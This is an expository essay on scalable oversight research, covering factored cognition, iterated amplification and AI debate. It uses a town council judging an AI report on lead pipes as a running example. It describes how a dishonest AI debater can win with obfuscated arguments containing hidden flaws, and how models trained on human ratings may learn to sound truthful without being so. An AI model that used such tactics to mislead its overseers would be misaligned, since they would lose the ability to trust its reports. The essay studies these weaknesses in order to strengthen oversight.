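# Scalable oversight, factored cognition and AI debate as ways for people to check AI-written analyses

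## The problem of checking an analysis you could not have written

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor could not do or fully check without help. Researchers first raised this problem in the context of training AI models. People now also have it when they ask about an unfamiliar subject using a "deep research" system (an AI model that searches the web and writes a long report with citations). Two of the main proposals are factored cognition, which splits a hard question into parts small enough to check, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

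### Sense-making, and why an AI's version of it is hard to check

Readers want such a report to help them with sense-making, which means gathering, weighing and organising information to reach an understanding they can act on. Different fields stress different parts of this. *An Overview of Sense-Making Research* (Dervin, 1983), a founding text in information science, describes how people in particular situations meet gaps in their understanding and build what they need to bridge them. On this view, people construct information, and its worth depends on how they use it. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in a definition quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes, also include the purpose, saying that people try to understand connections in order to "act effectively".

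Computer scientists at Xerox gave "sensemaking" a more mechanical meaning. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defined it as searching for a representation, such as a schema or an outline, and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. The paper's main case was a team designing a training course on laser printers. The team had to cover 21 printers, each with 300 to 6,000 pages of documents, and reworked its schema three times when it found facts that did not fit. Finding the relevant passages and putting them into a common form took over 75% of the project's time. A well-known model by Pirolli and Card describes intelligence analysts working in a similar way. As *VisPile* (2025) summarises the model, analysts sort documents into piles, read through the piles for reportable evidence, and gradually impose a structure on what they find.

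A deep research system does the slow part of this work. The reader gets the finished outline without doing the months of extraction, and so doesn't know which facts the system forced into a category and which it dropped.

Suppose a town council must decide whether to replace several thousand lead water pipes all now or over ten years. A council member with no training in engineering, toxicology or public finance asks a deep research system. It produces a forty-page report with a hundred sources, which recommends replacing the pipes over ten years and chemically treating the water in the meantime to keep lead from dissolving into it. The report counts the pipes, cites studies of lead in children's blood, estimates the cost per pipe, and weighs a health risk to some households against higher bills for all of them.

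Checking a report claim by claim is hard. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that one report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that a single difficult one can take hours to check. The checkers' attention faded over long sessions. Specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when checking a report about a neighbouring branch. Adding a second checker helped less than one would hope, because checkers slightly outside their field tended to defer to the first.

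Huang and colleagues then measured how well specialists do under good conditions. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field, had deep research systems answer the students' own research questions, and hid claims with known answers among those to be checked. Students had to pass this hidden test to receive full payment. Without assistance, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the students must have missed between a quarter and a half of the errors. The reports came from 2025 systems, but the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the result mostly reflects the checkers' ability and should stay relevant longer than a measurement of the systems would.

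Citations help less than they appear to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026, since superseded. Among the leading models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, as judged by an AI model calibrated against human review. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks with quite different results. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on one, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality on the other. The rate therefore depends a lot on the test, and newer models may well do better. But a hurried reader checks that the link works and the page is relevant, which is weak evidence that the claim is right. Even a faithful citation can point to an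 outdated or cherry-picked study, as Huang and colleagues note.

Other parts of an analysis have no correct answer to check against. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by nine systems on the same 40 tasks. Asked about Japan's elderly consumer market, one system produced long-range estimates and showed how they shift with the assumptions, while another divided the market into groups of customers. Both answered the question. With no correct report to compare against, Wu and colleagues relied on 1,099 criteria reviewed by people and on readers' preferences in blinded comparisons. That is reasonable, but the council could not learn whether ten years is too long from a preference between two reports on lead pipes. There is also little research on whether AI-written analyses lead to better decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*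 (2026), a review of AI in intelligence work from public sources, found no paper that measured this.

### Two uses of oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) sets out scalable oversight as a research problem, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Training has to use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by sweeping the mess under the rug. This overseer is competent but short of time, while the council member lacks both the time and the ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem in terms of ability, as supervising systems that "potentially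 outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

Most of the research is about training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if people can't tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being so. Better oversight would help people score outputs more accurately. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, the paper's lead author, gives the example of a "big report on public policy" and asks what feedback to give the AI that wrote it.

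The council member, by contrast, wants to know whether to believe the report. Some researchers do aim at this second use. In the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman says the goal is to use language models to answer factual questions "no human could otherwise answer". The same procedure can serve both purposes, since the answers a person reaches with a model's help can also be used to train the model. Most experiments measure whether the judge gets the right answer, which is close to what a reader cares about. In the talk, Michael counts this as a shortcoming, because the experiments had shown that supervisors became more accurate, but the field still had to show that training on their judgements produces more accurate models.

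Still, a method that works for training could fail a reader. For the results to carry over, the judge has to be reliable on the single case. Training averages over thousands of judgements, so a judge who errs at random a third of the time can still push a model in roughly the right direction, whereas the council decides once. (Consistent errors are another matter. They are worse in training, because the model learns to exploit them.)

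The reader also has to approach the question in a state of mind similar to the judge's. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal judge of a debate as someone with no prior leaning who does not know which side the AI system favours. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory, but the council member has already read the recommendation and probably believes that such systems are usually right.

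The effort a method takes matters too, because readers spend their own time on every report, whereas a laboratory can pay judges or replace them with an AI model. The method also has to handle the questions readers have. Most experiments offer two answers, one of them correct, but for a reader asking "now or over ten years", the best plan might be to do the schools this summer and the rest over six years.

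These conditions are hard to meet, and few studies test them directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Three ways of using more AI to check AI

Factored cognition means solving or checking a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each answered by a person or AI model that does not see the whole. For the pipe report, one worker could compare the pipe count with the town's records, another could check the report's description of what a cited study measured, and a third could redo the cost arithmetic. Someone then has to combine their answers into a verdict. The idea underlies two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification by Christiano and colleagues and recursive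 reward modelling by Leike and colleagues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes both as breaking a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

In judge-mediated debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less expert judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. In Michael and colleagues' version, both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then take turns, and the judge can ask questions, state how likely each answer seems, and end the debate when another round no longer looks worthwhile. One debater would tell the council member why ten years is safe, and the other would look for the weakest point in that case. Debate is meant to keep either system from getting away with a claim the other can convincingly refute, which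 works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In multi-agent discussion, several AI models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote, with no separate judge. Many papers call this "multi-agent debate", which can be confusing because none of the models has to persuade a human judge and they need not take opposing sides. The council member would see the result of the vote and still have to decide whether to trust it.

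### How researchers test these methods

To score a method, researchers need to know the right answers, so they take questions that have an answer key and give them to a judge who is weaker than the model. The judge may lack knowledge, as when a layperson faces specialist exam questions, or may lack access to the source material, which is called information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Because these were fiction, background knowledge was almost no help. The judge saw only the arguments and short quotations marked as genuine, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. This creates a clean gap between judge and debaters, but a somewhat artificial one, because the council member can open every source in the pipe report and instead has trouble understanding what it shows.

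The broader design is called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed. The model's ability on the task lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts or anything experts have written, and experts judge the results only at the end. For example, people with no clinical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. A technique that repeatedly passes such tests might be trusted where no expert can check the result.

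Bowman and colleagues acknowledge the shortcuts in their experiment. They used multiple-choice questions, with the answer key in place of experts, and told participants the right answer after each question, which wouldn't happen in real use. Non-experts working with the model scored higher than either the model or the non-experts did alone, but the researchers did not think this made the method safe for high-stakes use.

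A score means little without a baseline, and three are common. The simplest is the judge alone. The second is consultancy, introduced by Michael and colleagues, in which a single adviser argues for one of two answers, assigned at random. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a persuasive model argues for a falsehood and the judge can't tell. The adviser is wrong half the time, which makes consultancy comparable to debate, where one of the two sides is always wrong. The third is open consultancy, in which the adviser picks the answer to argue for. Recchia and colleagues take this version from Kenton and colleagues (2024), and note that an earlier one by Roger (2024) would be harder to beat.

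The choice between consultancy and open consultancy can determine whether a method looks useful. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI adviser is right on 80% of two-option questions when it picks its own answer. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the adviser is right, *a* the share of right advice the judge accepts, and *r* the share of wrong advice the judge rejects. The judge's accuracy is then *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. Under consultancy *p* is always 0.5, while under open consultancy it is 0.8 in this example.

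| Judge | Consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Always defers to the adviser | 50% | 80% |
| Accepts 90% of right advice, rejects 40% of wrong advice | 65% | 80% |
| Accepts 90% of right advice, rejects 70% of wrong advice | 80% | 86% |

The judge in the middle row has some skill and beats blind deference by 15 points under consultancy. Under open consultancy the same skill gains nothing, because the judge rejects as many right answers as wrong ones. A debate method that brought judges to 75% would be a large improvement on the 65%, but the judges would still have done better to take the adviser's word. To beat deference when the adviser is right 80% of the time, a judge must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate of right advice. When the adviser is right 95% of the time, it must be more than nineteen times the rate.

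Consultancy is still useful because half of its cases contain wrong advice, which gives researchers many chances to see whether judges catch it, and a judge who simply defers gets no credit. The table's comparison also depends on judges behaving the same way under both baselines, which they may not if they know the adviser is usually right.

The council's situation is closer to open consultancy, because the system recommended the answer it had reached, ten years. A checking method is worth the council's time if it does better than accepting the report unchecked. That is harder the more often the system is right about questions like this one, and the council cannot know how often that is.

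## The argument for factored cognition and its assumptions

Factored cognition is meant to let the council check the pipe report even though no council member could judge it as a whole. If people can check each small part and combine the results correctly, the verdict on the whole should be right.

### Many workers with fifteen minutes each

Ought is a research organisation that studies how machine learning can support careful thinking. Its project page *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who are equally able and motivated and have 15 minutes each. In the next round, every copy gets 100 copies of its own. With two layers of helpers, about 10,000 people put in some 2,500 hours of work. A third layer brings this to 250,000 hours, more than a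 century of full-time work, though nobody spends longer than 15 minutes on the question.

In 2016, Paul Christiano described the limiting case of the idea. He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. The machine therefore acts as a copy of Hugh who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but he used it to define precisely what a person would conclude after thinking for as long as a question deserves. Because Hugh chooses every step, the hope is that the whole system would also pursue his aims. Christiano left open whether practical versions could be as capable as other AI systems.

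A version that people can carry out works like this:

1. A worker receives a question and either answers it or writes sub-questions.
2. Each sub-question goes to a different worker, who sees only its wording and any attached documents.
3. That worker can split it again, until the questions are small enough to answer directly.
4. The answers go back to whoever asked, who combines them and may ask more.
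5. The first worker answers the original question.

Factored cognition deliberately isolates workers so that they can rely only on written information. Other people can then inspect each step, and an AI model can learn to imitate it.

### Training a model on the tree

Such trees quickly become too large to run. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method that avoids building them in full. A person splits a question, an AI model answers the sub-questions, and the person combines the answers. The researchers then train the model to produce the combined answer in a single step.

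At first the model's answers are random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model first learns to answer simple questions that the person can answer alone. With that help the person can answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns next, and so on. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. If all goes well, the first model eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

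Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after someone applies the same shuffle to 64 items up to 63 times. A question about 20 shuffles can be split into two: where 10 shuffles take the item, and where 10 more take it from there. On all five problems, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

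These problems were about as favourable as possible. A hand-written algorithm split them up in place of a person, and the smallest questions automatically received correct answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split up real problems.

The key assumption behind factored cognition is that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. Proponents argue that even a small improvement is enough for training. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can learn from that improvement, and the next round of training can build on it.

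The council needs more than that, because a verdict that is 10% better may still be wrong, and the council gets no later rounds in which to improve it. The trained model also doesn't keep the tree, and may reach its answers in a quite different way. Anyone who consults it about the pipe report would need the tree to check the report, but gets only a second answer to take on trust.

### The pipe report as a tree

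Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two designs for a public transport system. It starts with how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong, then splits these further. Costs, for example, divide into construction, maintenance, disruption and how to weigh present spending against future spending. The pipe report's case for waiting ten years could be split in much the same way:

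| Branch | Question for one worker | Could a council member check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes | Does the report's count match the town's records? | Yes, by comparing two documents |
| Pipes | Are the records complete for older houses? | No, this takes inspections |
| Health | Does the cited study contain the blood-lead figure in the report? | Usually |
| Health | Are the children in the study similar to the town's children? | Partly |
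| Health | Will the treatment work in this town's water for ten years? | No, this takes knowledge of water chemistry |
| Health | Does the report leave out studies that found greater harm? | No, this takes knowledge of the research |
| Cost | Does the number of pipes times the cost per pipe give the stated total? | Yes, with a calculator |
| Cost | Is the assumed interest rate on borrowing realistic? | Only with the finance officer's help |
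| Weighing | Is the saving worth the added risk to some households? | This is the council's own judgement, with no answer key |

The questions a council member can answer mostly test whether the system copied and calculated correctly, but the recommendation depends more on the treatment and the missing studies.

Splitting the treatment question further helps somewhat. It could become "How acidic is the town's water?", "Which chemical does the report propose?" and "What did towns with similar water measure after using it?" A council member could look up most of this, but deciding which towns count as similar still takes some chemistry. The council could pay an engineer to spend an hour on that one question, which is much cheaper than paying for a review of all forty pages.

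### Whether hard questions come apart

A verdict put together this way is reliable only if the question can be divided into parts, a worker can judge each part without seeing the rest, the parts include everything that matters, and errors in the parts don't build up. Critics who have worked in technology companies doubt that these assumptions hold for most hard problems, because companies have a strong incentive to split up intellectual work well and often fail.

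Sudden insight seems especially hard to divide into small tasks. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, an online post, gives the example of a puzzle put to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. A street has 50 to 500 houses, numbered 1 to *n*, and the house numbers on one side of house *x* add up to the same total as those on the other. The task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems, and he said it had come to him the minute he heard the question. It is hard to think of a set of 15-minute tasks that would have led to that answer.

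One reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* is that Ramanujan's thinking was not wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that can imitate them should be able to imitate him. That may be true, but such a system would be copying someone who has the insight, whereas factored cognition has to reach the insight by dividing the work among people who lack it.

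The puzzle itself can be split into small tasks, though. The two totals are equal when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so 451 workers could each take one value of *n* and test whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. One of them would find *n* = 288 and *x* = 204. The workers wouldn't discover Ramanujan's general solution, but anyone can confirm that the numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706. Checking an answer can take far less insight than finding it, and readers of an AI-written report only have to check the answers it gives.

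However, some checks need knowledge that takes months to build. For example, a problem in the middle of a mathematics textbook is written for readers who have worked through the first half. One critic imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can get as far as algebra in a day, and are then replaced by new workers. It is unclear how they could invent a technique that rests on calculus, or tell whether someone was using it well.

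Defenders answer that workers can write down concepts for others to use, and can begin by asking which approach to take. They also point out, correctly, that a tree of small questions can in principle carry out any computation. But people still have to find the right computation by combining 15-minute pieces of work. Only experiments can show whether they can do this for most important questions.

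### Missing context and missing questions

In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025), participants played a variant of Minesweeper, a game in which players use numbered clues to work out where mines are hidden. Their accuracy depended on the order of the subproblems and on whether they could record intermediate results. This supports writing each step down, as factored cognition requires, but it also means that people can reason poorly about a validly divided problem if the steps come in an awkward order.

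The parts of a real project also affect each other, which makes it harder to divide. One engineer describes teams of ten whose members constantly have to explain things to one another, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. In the pipe example, suppose that digging up a street shakes lead loose from neighbouring pipes still in use. The worker on the health branch reads about the treatment, and the worker on the cost branch reads the construction schedule. Both answer their questions correctly, but neither notices that ten years of digging would undermine the treatment.

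Longer questions, fuller answers and more time per worker would make such oversights less likely, but they would also make each worker's task more like reading the whole report, which the method was supposed to avoid.

A split can also leave out a question. If nobody asks whether the report omits important studies, every answer in the tree can be right and the verdict still wrong. Letting the AI system that wrote the report propose the split is risky because it may overlook the same things again. Christiano and colleagues put a person in charge of splitting, at least at first. They argue that there is no outside measure of a good answer, so the way the person splits questions and combines answers has to define the goal. But a council member who doesn't know the subject may not know what to ask.

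Critics compare this to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not the business. They expect an owner who was also a lawyer to write a better contract than the two together, even though people have had centuries to improve such collaborations. Defenders reply that a real owner can't afford to study law for a year, whereas a large enough tree might do the equivalent. This assumes that thousands of short shifts can add up to a year's study, which is the very point in dispute. (Debate takes another approach to missing questions, by giving an opposing AI system a reason to raise them.)

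### How errors add up

Suppose a verdict depends on 100 steps that all have to be right, and a worker gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If three workers do each step and each is wrong with probability *e*, their majority answer is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. For *e* = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to 97%.

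Voting helps much less when workers are less accurate. If each is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three gets all 100 steps right only about 6% of the time. Huang and colleagues' unassisted specialists averaged 60.8% accuracy. Three independent checkers with that accuracy on every claim would reach the right majority verdict on about 66% of claims. If checkers are right less than half the time, voting makes their results worse.

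Some analyses are less fragile than a chain of 100 steps. A wrong count for one street probably wouldn't change the council's decision. If an error could overturn the conclusion in only ten of the steps, a single worker who is right 99% of the time would get all ten right about 90% of the time.

But these figures assume that workers make different mistakes. Suppose instead that each worker is still wrong 1% of the time, but on some steps all three make the same mistake, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated study. Their other errors are independent.

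| Share of each worker's errors common to all three | Chance that the majority gets all 100 steps right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One tenth | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

If the workers share all their errors, the second and third workers add nothing. If they share half their errors, even an unlimited number of workers would only raise the chance from 60% to 61%. Copies of one AI model are likely to share many errors because they learned from the same data.

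Christiano draws a similar distinction in *Universality and security amplification*. If each member of a group has a random destructive urge on one day in a million, a large group is probably safe, because two members are very unlikely to have the urge at once. But voting does not protect against a situation that triggers the same failure in every copy.

Some errors may also spread because they are persuasive. For example, a worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply with an alarming message for the council. The workers above would then have to decide whether to pass it on. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top may be the ones people find hardest to ignore, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if every worker is honestly trying to help.

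### The comparison with organisations

Defenders of factored cognition think the critics rely too heavily on experience with companies. They argue that copies of one AI worker have the same goal, unlike employees, who have careers and rival interests. A tree of AI workers can also have as many coordinators as it needs, while a company has to limit how many it employs. Developers can work out a careful procedure once and give it to every copy instead of training each worker separately, as a company must. Christiano and colleagues also note that organisations often outperform individuals, despite their faults.

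The critics respond that coordination is hard even among people who share a goal. One of them had seen this often at startups of about 20 people, most of whom were not playing politics. People still didn't know what their colleagues knew, or how much work a request would create for someone else. This critic accepted that reusing a procedure across copies is an advantage, but thought researchers should test it on people first. Ought had already begun such tests, including one on programming puzzles.

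The success of large companies doesn't show that isolated workers could do the same in 15 minutes, because company employees spend months on a problem and talk to each other. Failures to split up some projects also don't show that a report on lead pipes can't be split up. Using factored cognition to build safe AI would require splitting up nearly every important problem, but the council only needs to split up this one.

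As the defenders argue, identical copies of one worker may have no rival interests, but they tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote does little to catch mistakes they share. The council would do better with checkers who rely on different sources and have different training, though such checkers may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

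## The theory of debate before a judge

In debate, an AI system is rewarded for finding what its opponent got wrong or left out, which may include questions that a tree of small tasks would have missed. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when this should lead the judge to the true answer, though mostly for an idealised judge who answers every small question correctly.

### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a simple game. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two can't both benefit from misleading the judge together.

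Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they say that whether this is true in a given setting can only be determined from evidence. They hope that where it is true, each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that AI systems will learn this strategy by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs learn.

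They designed the game mainly for training, after which nobody has to run a debate. The council, however, would want to read one.

Suppose two AI debaters, whom many papers call Alice and Bob, argue before a council member about a town's lead pipes. Alice defends a plan to treat the water chemically while replacing the pipes over ten years, and Bob argues for replacing them all now. Bob says the treatment may not work in this town. Alice cites another town where lead levels halved after the same treatment. Bob shows from published tests that the other town's water is much less acidic, and says the chemical works poorly in acidic water. Alice replies that the plan includes equipment to make the water less acidic first. Bob then quotes the plan's schedule, which has that equipment starting in year four. Alice has no answer. The council member checks the schedule, sees that Bob is right, and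 rejects the plan because it would leave households exposed to lead for three years.

She began with a question about water chemistry that she couldn't answer, and ended by looking up a date.

A debate should end when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up, not as soon as the answer looks obvious to the judge. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate before either of these replies could have chosen wrongly.

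### Why one line of argument can be enough

The pipe debate did not cover the pipe count, the interest rate or the studies that the report left out. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points, replies, and replies to replies, and a debate follows a single path through it.

That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong. A strong Bob would have used a better objection than the treatment if he had one, and a strong Alice would have answered the point about the schedule if she could. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't judge the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. The comparison is limited because, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes, few problems come in the form of a two-player game.

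Strong debaters would also help with questions that have more than two answers. A debater who is free to choose an opening answer should propose the best one, because otherwise the opponent will propose it and win. Debaters can't do this in an experiment where the researchers assign the two answers in advance.

A debate over how many prime numbers lie below one million shows how much work the judge can avoid. There are 78,498, but suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. These two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over one number. The judge only has to check the additions and whether that number is prime. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, or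 about 10³⁰, the debate takes only 100 rounds.

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and Irving and colleagues use these classes to describe what a judge can settle. They model the human judge as a program that runs in "polynomial time", meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI system supplies evidence for it to check, it can settle the larger class NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to fill in. Ordinary training from human ratings corresponds to NP, because a person has to recognise a good answer unaided.

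Adding an opponent lets the judge settle more problems. When each side makes one statement, Alice wins if there is some statement *x* for which the judge *H* says yes whatever reply *y* Bob gives. In symbols, with *q* for the question, this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

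Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The results assume perfect debaters who can't fake evidence and a judge who applies the rules without mistakes. In the paper's one experiment, two AI agents argued over a handwritten digit that the judge, a simple image classifier, could not see. Each agent could reveal a few real pixels but couldn't invent any. With six pixels revealed in all, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The pipe debate worked because the schedule was a real document that the council member could open.

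### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read, across the question and the debate, to be sure of the right verdict when one debater is honest.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has *s* steps, each combining two bits into one, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step Bob pointed to, two for its inputs and one for its result, for a total of 23.

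Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for essentially every problem debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question, so doubling that length adds only a few bits. The judge can't do much better, because an answer that depends on all *n* bits of the question requires reading at least log₂(*n*) bits.

The theorem is hard to apply to the council's decision because it requires everyone in the game to agree beforehand on what the calculation is. That condition holds for a circuit, but nobody has agreed on the calculation that turns health risks and water bills into a recommendation. Bob's best objection may be that Alice is doing the wrong calculation. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which ensures that Bob always finds the faulty step.

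### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested whether an honest debater can find the fault in practice. As Irving recalled in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, people argued over physics problems before a human judge who didn't know the answer. Whenever dishonest debaters found a winning trick, the researchers changed the rules to block it. One trick was to use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning only after hearing the reply. Cross-examination stopped this by making debaters commit to a definition.

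The researchers found no fix for another trick, which they called an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the error is either. In Irving's account, an honest debater could only say that something in the argument was wrong, and the dishonest debater would reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

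For example, suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and 92, so she splits her claim into ten smaller ones: that there is no divisor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 92. Nine of these are true, but the claim about 81 to 90 is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

Here Bob can try every divisor in a few minutes. But suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its divisors, so Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false and that one of the ranges must contain a divisor. No known method would let him find out which one in a reasonable time, and Alice doesn't know either. If Bob picks a range at random, he finds the flaw one time in ten when Alice uses ten ranges, and one time in a thousand when she uses a thousand.

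The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, and true conclusions with long proofs would lose. But if she accepts every long argument that nobody refutes, obfuscated arguments win. In the pipe report, an obfuscated argument could be a statistical model that predicts no harm to children but has one wrong adjustment among a hundred.

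This is a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Barnes and Christiano thought it might also limit iterated amplification, since the person at the top of a tree has the same trouble finding one bad branch. Irving said in 2026 that any scalable oversight method will probably run into the problem once AI systems go beyond what people can supervise, and that it still had no good solution.

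### Making the debaters do only what they can

Researchers have since designed rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. Each set of rules works for some kinds of argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses cross-examination for questions that a long but manageable procedure would settle. Each step of the procedure is either a calculation or a small human judgement that the debaters can predict. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, repeats the procedure and points to the first wrong result, which the judge checks. The judge therefore makes very few judgements. The paper proves that the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher reward, even if it has only enough computing time to carry out such a procedure.

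Obfuscation doesn't work here because Bob can recheck everything. But the theorem requires that he can, so it doesn't cover many of the questions people wanted to use debate for. If each claim splits into 100 others, five levels deep, the tree has 100⁵ (ten billion) claims at the bottom. Alice would have to work through all of them, even though the judge would need to check only one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick a claim where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

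Suppose Alice presents an argument with 100 necessary steps and has hidden one error that neither debater can find. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right, so, as with the 100-step verdict earlier, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. To win, Alice has to show that Bob has misjudged a particular step, but she can't because she doesn't know where the error is.

But Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all 100 steps are true, his 99% estimate for each is too low by only one percentage point, and Alice may be unable to prove such a small difference. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Under that condition, an honest Alice can win, and for every dishonest strategy, Bob has a reply that wins with a similar amount of computing.

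Irving adds in an online comment that Alice must be able to answer the smaller claims correctly. Without this requirement, mathematicians could rewrite almost any problem so that it appeared to have plenty of independent evidence, but Alice couldn't tell whether each piece was true.

### Why fragile arguments cost more to check

The prover-estimator guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it holds only on average over many questions and Bob's winning reply may depend in a complicated way on what Alice does.

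*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that work on each question separately, for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks one part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. At the end, the judge decides whether the last claim is true. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, so he can play his role without knowing which parts are false.

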